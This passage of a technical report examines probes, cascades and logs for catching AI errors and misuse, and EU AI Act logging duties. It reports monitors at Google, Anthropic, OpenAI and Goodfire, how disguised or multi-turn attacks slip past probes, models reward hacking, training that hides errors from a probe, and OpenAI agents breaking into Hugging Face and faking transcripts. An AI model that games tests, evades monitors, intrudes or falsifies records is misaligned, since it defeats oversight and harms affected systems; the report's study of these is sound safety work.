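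| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| The same attention probe, with maximums used instead | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| Highest ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |

A probe that also used maximums during training did better than the one in the third row, flagging 8% of harmless long prompts and missing 0.4% of long attacks.

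An operator who monitors doubt must also choose how to combine token scores. Averaging the doubt score over every token in a 20-page discharge summary will hide a single wrong dose. Taking the maximum will flag more correct summaries as they get longer. Obeso and colleagues' probes largely avoid this problem because they score each name, date or citation separately. Averaging worked for ACUTE, but the outputs were short. Nobody has tested the ten-token window on factual errors, though it would be easy to try.

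Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. An attention probe trained this way had a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe. The team also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the better versions. The best design performed about as well as the selected probe.

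A probe's error rate depends partly on the random starting point of its training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on separate validation data. Compared with a typical starting point, this lowered the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by a median of only 0.3. Changing the design mattered more. With typical starting points, the error was 6.4% for the plain-average design and 2.5% for the best design.

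### What the cascade adds

A cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on the uncertain cases. Google's version uses two thresholds on the probe's score $f$. Below $\tau_1$ the prompt passes, above $\tau_2$ the system treats it as an attack, and between them a prompted language model decides:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

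Kramár and colleagues compare detectors by a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, because attacks are rare and even a small false-alarm rate would disturb many innocent users.

| Detector | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% |

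The paper describes the probe as more accurate than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The table supports this only for Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three models. The published error totals also don't match the stated formula, which gives missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. The totals instead match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. Recalculating with a weight of 5 raises all the totals, and Flash still performs better than the selected probe.

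When the probe passed 8% of cases to Flash, the error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. In a separate comparison, a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. These figures describe different settings. If all prompts cost the same to check, passing on 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as passing on all of them, and a cost of one-fiftieth would mean passing on about 2%.

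Sending more cases to the language model reduced the error up to a point, then increased it, apparently because the probe correctly classified some clear cases that the language model got wrong. The more expensive Pro model was also a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

The later stages of a cascade cannot catch attacks that the first stage lets through. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, while Flash missed 21%. On attacks that developed over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

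A hospital that uses a probe to score a model's doubt can miss errors the model makes confidently. A cascade for drug doses might release answers with low doubt scores, withhold those with high scores, and have a larger model compare the rest with the drug label. A wrong dose with a low doubt score would be released without that comparison. Where an error could kill someone, the hospital would do better to check every dose against the label, whatever the probe's score.

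### Anthropic's classifiers against misuse

Anthropic developed a similar system in the same month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more compute-intensive ones, which reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. The system combines linear probes on the model's hidden states with separate text classifiers.

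Its new classifiers examine each response together with the conversation before it, because earlier ones examined only the output and attackers could exploit that. Error detection needs the same context. A daily maximum of 4 grams of paracetamol is reasonable for a healthy adult but dangerous for a small child, and a detector given only the answer "4 grams" could not distinguish the two cases.

The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) compares the two systems. Anthropic's probes use all the model's layers and cover both the prompt and the response, whereas Google's use one layer and cover only the prompt. Anthropic tested for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and got strong results against people trying to break the system, while Google tested for help with cyberattacks. According to the digest, cyberattacks are the harder subject, so the results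 can't show which design is better.

### OpenAI's first layer

OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own models as well as its users. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token the model writes. Anything suspicious goes to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last. They examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the order of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

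OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If the case looks like a serious security breach, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. This estimate is for the entire system, and the probes probably account for a very small part of the added computation.

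OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, gives the stages names:

- Layer 0: activation probes
- Layer 1: a model-based reviewer
- Layer 2: an investigative agent
- Layer 3: automated investigation, followed by a human response

This system covers OpenAI's internal traffic. For customers, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two protections. With GPT-5.6, the company added activation classifiers that detect abuse of the model for cyberattacks. With Astra, it added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. According to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, these classifiers cover all external use of Astra with tools, in parallel with the internal setup.

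Customers see the monitor's result only when it interrupts a task. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the software may ask the user to review the action before continuing. Through the API, the task ends. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Because the monitor is meant to detect unauthorised behaviour, it could also miss a wrong dose that a model writes into a patient's record while following instructions.

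### Goodfire's probes for cheating

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for reading and changing models' internals, builds monitors for other organisations. Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a platform that customers can use to examine models, improve their behaviour and monitor them in production.

Goodfire's most detailed recent example concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what its developer wanted, for instance by copying an answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three large open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of agent tasks. The count seems broad, since the paper's examples include a model reasoning about hidden tests as well as plain copying from memory.

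To find an internal signal, they compared hidden states on simple made-up examples of code with and without cheating. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{cheating}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{honest}}$$

and the score for a new token is $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}$. This involves no fitting beyond taking two averages. The researchers then looked for ordinary web text that scored highly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of being fast in use, which suggests that the direction stands for something like gaming a measure and not just a habit of coding style.

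Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a language model reading the visible reasoning had missed, and that they worked well beyond their training data. This is more encouraging than most results from applying error probes to new data. Cheating may be easier to detect than errors because cheating on one task has a lot in common with cheating on another, while a wrong drug dose and a wrong loan calculation may have little in common apart from being wrong. Goodfire sells monitoring, so an independent test would make the result more convincing.

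### No documented production monitor for doubt

| Organisation | What its monitor reads | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hidden states for the user's prompt | Requests for help with cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | Hidden states and text of the whole exchange | Jailbreaks, including requests for help with weapons |
| OpenAI, internal use | Hidden states at every token written, then reasoning and actions | Unauthorised or destructive behaviour |
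| OpenAI, customers' use | Hidden states for misuse; reasoning and actions for misbehaviour | Cyber abuse and unauthorised behaviour |
| Goodfire's research probes | Hidden states during agent tasks | Reward hacking |

None of these developers documents a production monitor that scores uncertainty or catches factual errors. One could exist without being disclosed, but customers can't rely on a safeguard that hasn't been publicly described or tested. The monitors above don't fill this gap, because a wrong answer that involves no deception or harmful intent contains nothing they look for.

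The closest example is a proof of concept from Goodfire that uses a probe trained to detect hallucinations. Two of the company's leaders discuss it in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Goodfire used the probe to steer the model while it was writing, and also as a source of reward in further training, so that the model learned to hallucinate less.

The second use, training a model against the probe, can damage the probe as a monitor. The model can raise its reward by making fewer errors, or by changing its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects its errors, in which case the alarms fall while the errors remain. The Goodfire speakers take this risk seriously. An operator who trains a model against one probe should measure the error rate with human labels or an independent detector, because the probe can no longer show whether the training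 worked.

Developers don't say why they monitor misuse before errors, but there are some likely reasons. A successful cyberattack can harm people outside the conversation, and the developer may be held responsible for it. Misuse is also easier to define across millions of users than error is, because whether an answer is wrong depends on the question, the date and often on facts about one patient that the developer never sees. A hospital is better placed than OpenAI or Google to label errors in its own work.

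### What customers of closed models can get

*Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, observes that a customer of a closed model can inspect the outputs, tool calls and logs but has to trust the provider to monitor the model's internals. The developers' probes don't change this, because they run inside the provider's systems and customers don't receive their scores.

Customers who cannot access a model's internal activations can monitor only its text and, for some models, its token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's chat API could return log probabilities for up to 20 likely tokens at each position from models such as GPT-4o, but not from its reasoning models. Google's cloud service could return them for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's API did not return them. Availability varies by model, so a buyer should confirm it for the exact version and reasoning setting it plans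 to use before building a detector that depends on these probabilities.

Even where logprobs are available, a few details affect what the customer can compute.

A limit on the number of alternatives means that entropy is only known within a range. Take the invented paracetamol example again, in which "4", "3" and "2" have probabilities of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.03, and suppose the interface returns only those three. The remaining 0.02 could belong to one other token or be spread over the whole vocabulary. If $r$ is the missing probability and $N$ the number of missing tokens, the true entropy lies between

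$$H_{\text{low}} = -\sum_{i\,\text{returned}} p_i \ln p_i - r\ln r \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{low}} + r\ln N$$

With 200,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the value is between 0.61 and 0.86. This range is narrow when the model is confident and widens as more probability is missing, which tends to happen when the customer most wants to know the value. With twenty alternatives instead of three, less probability is usually missing.

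The customer should also find out whether the probabilities come from before or after temperature scaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the software doubles the logits before the softmax, and the probability of "4" rises from 0.82 to 0.97. A threshold set on one kind of probability would be badly wrong for the other.

If the interface returns only text, the customer can sample several answers, ask the model for a percentage on each of several candidate answers, or have an open-weight observer model read the answer. For dosing, a closed model with good logprobs could be more useful than a slightly more accurate one without them, but only if the logprobs predict errors on the hospital's own questions. A few hundred labelled answers would be enough to check this before the hospital signs a contract.

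### Software for open-weight models

An organisation that runs an open-weight model can read all of the model's internal activity, but software that serves models quickly does not always make that activity easy to access.

vLLM and SGLang are free programs for serving open-weight models to many users at once. Both can return logprobs for each token along with the text. SGLang also has an option, which the operator switches on when starting the server, to return hidden states. These normally come from the last layer, though, and many of the best probes read earlier ones. Operators of vLLM have usually had to add their own code to copy hidden states from the layer they want.

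Code that reads a model's hidden states is hard to add to a server. The server processes tokens from many users together, so the code must match each hidden state to the right request. To save time, the server may also record a sequence of operations on the graphics processor and replay it for each new token. The replay can skip code that an engineer has attached to a layer, and turning the replay off slows every answer.

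Slower software is often good enough for developing a probe. Hugging Face's Transformers library can return the hidden states of every layer with a single setting. NNsight, a research library, lets a user read or change a hidden state at any layer while the model runs, using a few lines of Python, so it works for both fitting probes and steering experiments. The LM-Polygraph package collects many published uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and P(True), so that an operator can compare them on the same questions. Some of these scores need only text, so customers of closed models can use them too.

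It makes sense for an organisation to compare the simple scores first, and to fit a probe with the slow software if those scores miss too many errors. The probe should be connected to the live server only if it beats the simple scores on the organisation's own data, because connecting it takes most of the engineering work and many probes will not perform well enough to justify that.

A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company may not get access to its hidden states. If the host offers only an ordinary API, the customer gets text and perhaps logprobs, as with a closed model. To get the hidden states, the customer can rent only the processors and install the serving software themselves, or run a second copy of the model to recompute the states from logged answers.

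*Rogue AI agents* gives an example of what an outside team can build with this kind of access. The author's group trained probes on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B, using hidden states from just before the model called a tool. One probe predicted whether the call was necessary, with 75% accuracy on gpt-oss-20b and 71% on Gemma 3 27B. Another predicted how risky the call was, with 90% and 89% accuracy, respectively.

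Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. If 90% of the calls had been low-risk, a rule that labeled every call low-risk would have scored as well as the probe. The author also asks whether the probes mostly recover information already in the text. This question matters for a risk score for tool calls because the tool's name may reveal much of the risk. Probes on raw hidden states are simpler than probes on sparse autoencoder features and predicted better, so a bank that wants the best detector should start with them.

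### Speed, money and staff

A linear probe on a hidden state of 8,000 numbers takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Generating a token with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion, nearly nine million times as many.

Moving the hidden states can cost far more than the probe does. Suppose a server runs a model with 80 layers of 8,000 numbers each, stores each number in two bytes and writes 2,000 tokens per second across all its users:

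| What leaves the graphics processor | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of all 80 layers | 2.6 GB |
| Hidden states of one layer | 32 MB |
| One probe score per token | 4 kB |

It is therefore worth running the probe on the same processor as the model and sending out only the score. The operator then cannot apply a different probe later unless it keeps the hidden states or can recompute them.

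Extra checks take more computation than probes. Sending every answer to a second model of the same size, which reads it and reasons about it, could roughly double the computation. A cascade that passes on 8% of answers adds only about 8%, if each check takes about as much computation as an answer. In a service that handles 100,000 answers a month, that is 8,000 checks, which a language model can easily do. If a pharmacist did them at three minutes each, they would take 400 hours a month, or about two and a half full-time jobs.

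For most organisations, people will be the main expense. Someone has to run the model, connect the probe to the server and retest the probe whenever the model changes, and someone who knows the field has to label answers. For commercial help, The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Goodfire charges business customers $1,000 per person per month for Silico, a platform that uses AI agents to study models. Projects in which Goodfire's engineers work with the customer can easily cost more than a million dollars.

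A small hospital is unlikely to spend a million dollars on a detector that might raise the AUROC by 0.03. It could afford a Silico seat at $12,000 a year, but it would still need a pharmacist to label the answers and an engineer to keep the probe running. A large bank that already serves its own models has most of the staff it would need, so testing a probe would add fairly little cost.

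## What a record of prompts and responses keeps and what it loses

The simplest log contains a model's input and output text. It omits the hidden states, but the model computes those only from the tokens and its parameters, so anyone who still has both can recompute them months later, a process called replay.

### Recomputing hidden states from a log

Write $x_1, \dots, x_t$ for the tokens up to position $t$ and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The hidden state at layer $\ell$ is

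$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t;\ \theta)$$

and $F_\ell$ has no random step. Chance enters only when the software picks each token, and the log already shows which one it picked. A replay therefore doesn't generate anything. It passes the recorded prompt and answer through the model and saves the hidden states on the way.

Running a saved prompt and response back through the model is usually faster than the original run. A model writes a 300-token answer one token at a time, but it can process 300 existing tokens together in one pass. That pass yields the attention weights, the logprobs and the full next-token distribution at every step.

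A replay can also use detectors built after the model answered. Suppose a hospital discovers in March that its model has been getting some children's doses wrong since January. It can train a probe on the known errors, replay the logged answers from those three months, and check the highest-scoring ones first. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on logging from the European standards body, acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. An exact record of the tokens addresses this problem well because most other signals can be computed from it later.

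Recomputing hidden states or sampling more answers to a logged prompt requires the same model that produced the original response. An operator of an open-weight model can keep a copy of each version it has used. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive. A customer of a closed model can't recompute the hidden states, and can't sample more answers once the provider retires the model. The customer can still have another model read the logged text.

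### What a replay needs

A transcript can look complete to a reader and still be useless for an exact replay. Each hidden state depends on all the tokens before it, so one missing sentence at the start changes nearly everything after it. The log needs:

- the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions
- any retrieved documents, in the version the model read
- earlier turns of the conversation and the results of tool calls
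- the model's reasoning, including any that the user didn't see
- the special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends
- the exact model, with any fine-tuning, and the precision of its numbers

It is easy to forget to log the text of retrieved documents. If the log records only that the model read the paracetamol label, and the manufacturer has since revised the label, the replay will use the wrong text. Software that drops old turns from the model's input to save space causes a similar problem, because the saved conversation is longer than the one the model received.

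Storing token IDs is safer than storing text, because the same text can be made of different tokens. A model can write DEEPSEEK one letter at a time, for example, instead of as the usual four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Tokenizing the stored text again will produce the usual four, and the hidden states will differ from those the model had when it wrote the word.

Temperature and other sampling settings don't change the hidden states of tokens that are already fixed, but they are needed to sample ten more answers under the original conditions and compute semantic entropy. If the operator was steering the model, the log must also record the steering direction and strength, because steering changes the hidden states directly.

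| What someone may want later | From the visible prompt and answer | From all the tokens and the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and token probabilities | Only roughly, if the model also read other text | Yes, apart from rounding |
| More answers to the same prompt | Only if nothing else was in the prompt | Yes, with the sampling settings |
| Reasoning that the user didn't see | No | Yes, as part of the logged tokens |
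| What the software did with the answer | No | No |

### Why a replay differs slightly from the original

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of additions can change a total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

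Each number in a hidden state comes from thousands of such additions, and their order can depend on what else the server is doing, because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that identical requests get different answers mainly because the size of these batches changes. The lab rejected the popular explanation that parallel parts of the processor finish in an unpredictable order. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it says that a typical pass through a model contains no operation for which this order matters.

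Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing software, reports that a thousand identical runs produced 80 different outputs. It also reports that every run matched when the calculations added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Morph puts the overhead of this method at about 34%. Thinking Machines Lab released code for it.

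Those runs generated the text again. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the text then diverges. A replay is more stable because it feeds in the recorded tokens, so the text can't change. The remaining differences are usually small. In the earlier two-number example, the probe gave a 71.1% chance of error. If rounding changed the first number from 1.2 to 1.21, a much larger change than usual, the estimate would rise to 71.5%.

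Larger jumps are possible in mixture-of-experts models because they send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can occasionally change which ones.

Even a tiny change in a score matters when the score is close to a threshold. If the hospital withholds answers that score above 71.3%, it would have released this answer based on the original score but would withhold it based on the replay. A replay therefore can't establish what the live detector did, so the log should include the detector's original score.

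An operator can check a replay against stored logprobs. If the recomputed logprobs match the logged ones except for rounding, the replay almost certainly used the right tokens and the right model. A large gap suggests that something is missing or has changed, such as the system prompt. The operator can find out how much difference is normal by replaying a few hundred exchanges on the day they happen.

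### Why replay can't replace live monitoring

A replay happens after the model has answered. If a nurse has already given the dose, a high doubt score helps the investigator but comes too late to protect the patient. The software can hold back an answer based on the probe's score only if the probe runs before the software releases that answer.

Replaying the day's records each evening could catch a wrong dose in a prescription for the next morning, but it would be too late for doses given that afternoon. Replay is better suited to work that can wait, such as investigating an incident, testing a new probe on last month's traffic, or finding other patients who may have received a similar wrong answer.

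### How much storage the hidden states take

An operator could avoid replay by saving the hidden states themselves. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, at two bytes per number, each token takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 1.3 MB. The table gives totals for an exchange of 2,000 tokens, including the prompt, and for a service that handles 100,000 such exchanges a month and keeps them for six months.

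| What the operator keeps | One exchange | Six months of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of all 80 layers, every token | 2.6 GB | 1.6 million GB |
| Hidden states of one layer, every token | 33 MB | 20,000 GB |
| Hidden state of one layer, one token | 16 KB | 10 GB |
| One four-byte score per token | 8 KB | 5 GB |
| The token numbers, four bytes each | 8 KB | 5 GB |

An operator who can keep the model has little reason to save every hidden state, because the model can recompute them from the recorded prompts and responses. The hidden states from 54 exchanges take up more space than a 70-billion-parameter model. A long prompt, such as a 50,000-token patient record, would add 66 GB to a single exchange.

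Research laboratories sometimes store much more data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models. Producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes (110 million GB), roughly 70 times the largest total in the table. But this was done once, for tools that many researchers can use, whereas a hospital would be storing new hidden states every month.

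In the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026), who develops probes, also considers it infeasible to keep everything a model computes during use, and prefers a probe that checks for specific concepts.

Keeping one layer's hidden state for one token is a good compromise for a probe that reads only the end of an answer. The state takes up 16 KB and lets the operator refit the probe on new labels without running the model. The operator still needs to replay the text through the model to switch to another layer or find the doubtful word in a long answer.

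### A proposed log entry

The following entry would let a hospital score its answers, investigate a mistake and replay the exchange. The example values are invented.

| Field | Example | Why the log needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, request number and user | 3 March, 14:02; request 88214; ward 6 | Connects the answer to a patient and to later events |
| Fingerprint of the model's files | 9f3c… | A provider or engineer can change a model without changing its name |
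| Precision, serving software and processor | 16-bit numbers; software version; processor type | Keeps rounding differences small in a replay |
| All token numbers, in order, including hidden reasoning | 2,000 numbers | The hidden states depend on every one |
| Source and version of each document | Drug label, revised 12 January | Shows whether the model made the error or copied it |
| Sampling and steering settings | Temperature 0.7; no steering | Allows fair sampling of more answers |
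| Logprobs of the written tokens and their main alternatives | "4": −0.20; "3": −2.04 | Gives simple doubt scores at once and checks a replay |
| Live doubt score, detector version and threshold | 0.71; probe 3; 0.60 | Rounding or a new probe could change the result later |
| Hidden state at the end of the answer (optional) | 8,192 numbers | Allows a refit of the probe without a replay |
| Action taken, and any correction | Sent to pharmacist; dose changed to 3 g | Can't be recomputed, and provides a label for training |

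A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The entry has no random seed because a replay uses the recorded tokens. A seed would be useful only for generating the same text again, and ordinary serving software might not reproduce the text even with the seed.

The entry is small. Suppose the model wrote 300 of the 2,000 tokens, and the log keeps 20 alternatives for each of those 300 at eight bytes per alternative. The alternatives take 48 KB, the optional hidden state 16 KB and the token numbers 8 KB. A doubt score for each token the model wrote brings the total to about 74 KB. A month of 100,000 exchanges would need less than 8 GB.

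A customer of a closed model can record the prompt it sent, the documents, the settings, the answer and the model name the provider reports, but it can't fill in every field of the record. If the provider returns logprobs, they are the most valuable addition because the customer can't recompute them.

The log also has to be stored where the model can't change it, and the model has to remain available to investigators. Both issues arose when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages, but agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had "deactivated,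 encrypted, and restricted". The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems. Three articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
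| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, such as a hospital or bank that uses the system | Monitor its operation and keep the logs under their control, also for at least six months |

These duties don't apply yet, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment now in force, changed their timetable. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Another law firm, Cobalt, lists creditworthiness assessments among those uses, so the December 2027 date matters to a bank. For systems in Annex I, which covers products under other safety laws, the AI Act's *Article 12* page gives the date as 2 August 2028. A dosing tool that counts as a medical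 device would probably fall under Annex I. A general chatbot that staff use for background reading might not be high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act describes the purpose of the log in more detail than its contents. The log must help identify situations where the system may present a risk, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and help deployers monitor its operation. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The main exception is remote biometric identification, for which Article 12 lists minimum contents such as the times of use and the input data that led to a match.

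The Act doesn't require logs to include token probabilities, hidden states or doubt scores, but it arguably covers a doubt alarm indirectly. If software withholds a dose because a probe's score is too high, the alarm helps identify a risk, and a log without it would poorly explain how the system worked. Even on this reading, the Act would cover only operators who already use such a detector and wouldn't require anyone to build one.

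Spain's AI agency has published a non-binding guide to these articles. AESIA (2025) suggests recording the model's version and configuration, the input data, the outputs and measures of their quality. Its example for a system that delivers insulin includes the dose, the patient's blood glucose before and after, and any alerts, but not how confident the system was in the dose. Its example for biometric recognition at work does include a confidence level for each identification. The insulin record would benefit from one too, since a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong timesheet entry.

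The phrase "under their control" in Articles 19 and 26 matters to customers of closed models. A hospital using such a model controls its own record of prompts and answers, but not the scores from probes inside the provider's systems. If it wants those scores for an investigation, its contract with the provider needs to give it a right to them.

### What draft standards and logging software ask for

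Two European standards will explain how to meet Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Leon Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither was final. The first, CEN's general logging standard (ISO/IEC 24970), had reached the final-draft stage. The second, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, builds on the first and ties it to the Act. A company that follows an officially adopted standard of this kind is presumed to comply with the law, so the final wording will influence what many systems record.

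The 2025 draft of the general standard lists events that should trigger logging, including software errors, unusual inputs, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists the information to record: error codes and messages, their severity, recovery attempts, times and component identifiers. Such records suit software that fails visibly, but a model produces no error code when it gives the wrong dose in confident wording.

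Neither the draft's table of contents nor VDE's summary of its clauses mentions token probabilities or hidden states. The triggers for unusual inputs could still involve either, because an operator has to detect such inputs somehow. A detector could use hidden states, though it would tend to miss errors about familiar drugs.

The *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A dosing assistant could meet both conditions and still give a wrong dose. The draft framework also lists changes in prediction accuracy among the events a log can include, but these describe performance over many answers rather than the accuracy of any single one.

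OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data that software records about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for generative AI, including the model's name, temperature, seed, system instructions, retrieved documents and number of reasoning tokens. It has no dedicated field for logprobs or hidden states, but it has general fields for the name and value of an evaluation score. An operator could use these to record a doubt score without inventing a new format.

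A log that follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* may still contain too little to replay an exchange. Under these conventions, a record of a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, but those are enough for a replay only if the operator has archived the document's text. Logging software may also shorten long messages. In the April 2026 version, prompts, responses and system instructions are all opt-in, so an operator who keeps the default settings may record the number of tokens but not the text.

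### Privacy and retention

There are good reasons not to record prompts and responses by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier text, requires logging software that captures them to offer a way to turn this off, partly because users may type in personal information and partly because the data can be large. A hospital's prompts contain diagnoses, and a bank's contain incomes and debts. The exact log needed for replay therefore also holds a detailed copy of this information.

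Saving hidden states in place of text doesn't keep the text secret. Anyone with the same model can test a guess at the text by running it through the model and comparing the result with the stored hidden states. If the log holds a hidden state for every token, they can recover the text one token at a time, in order, by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the closest match. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 2,000-token exchange takes at most 256 million tries, which one high-end processor could probably do in a day or two.

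Recovering the text from a single hidden state at the end of an answer is harder, because one has to guess the whole text at once. Someone could still use that state to confirm a suspicion, for example about which of ten known patients the question concerned. A natural language autoencoder might also reveal the general topic. An operator should therefore protect stored hidden states as carefully as the patient's record, and delete them when it deletes the text. A doubt score reveals far less, but a score attached to a named patient is still information about that patient.

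For privacy, replay is better than storing hidden states. The tokens already contain all the sensitive information, so storing hidden states as well only adds another place from which it can leak. An operator that has the model can store the tokens under strict access rules, recompute hidden states for a particular investigation, and delete those states afterward.

How long to keep the log depends on how long an error takes to come to light. The effects of a paracetamol overdose usually appear within days, but a loan applicant may not learn for years that a bank refused the loan because of a miscalculation. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions under EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* goes further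 for irreversible harm, tying retention to the time it takes to identify and attribute the harm.

Keeping logs longer also exposes more people if someone steals them. VDE's summary of the draft standard advises long-term storage only for logs that regulation or other legal duties require. One compromise is to delete the text of routine exchanges after the required period, keep the scores and corrections for longer with names removed, and set aside the full entries for suspected errors.

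Articles 12, 19 and 26 cover the logs but not the model that produced the answers. An operator could therefore keep every token for six months but delete the old model after an update in the second month, and would then be unable to replay any of the earlier answers. An operator using an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping each version for as long as its logs. This adds no personal data unless the operator fine-tuned the model on patients' or customers' records.

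## From a score to a decision in medicine, finance and other high-stakes work

A doubt score protects people only if software or a person acts on it. The software can release the answer, release it with a warning, withhold it (abstention) or send it to a reviewer. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### When a review pays

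Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $C$ the cost of releasing a wrong answer and $r$ the cost of a review. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of $pC$. A review costs $r$ either way, and nothing more if the reviewer corrects every error. The review is therefore cheaper when $r < pC$, or

$$p > \frac{r}{C}$$

If a pharmacist's check costs £3 and a wrong dose costs £3,000 on average, the hospital should review any answer with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If an error costs only £60, the threshold is 5%.

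Reviewers also miss errors, and the other two actions have costs of their own:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release | $pC$ |
| Release with a warning | $w + (1-h)\,pC$ |
| Withhold | $a$ |
| Send to a reviewer | $r + (1-k)\,pC$ |

Here $k$ is the share of errors the reviewer catches, $h$ is the share a user catches because of the warning, $w$ is the time the warning takes, and $a$ is the loss from leaving the user without an answer. The operator picks the action with the lowest loss. With an imperfect reviewer, the threshold for review rises to $r/(kC)$, so it doubles if the reviewer catches only half the errors. The loss $a$ can be very high in an emergency, because a nurse may need a dose immediately.

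The rule assumes that $p$ is calibrated, that every error does about the same harm and that reviewers always have time for another case. If reviewers are overloaded, they should start with the answers that have the highest $pC$. The rule also releases confident errors, because the detector gives them a low $p$.

### Ten thousand answers and 1,140 alarms

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 2% are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers.

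| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
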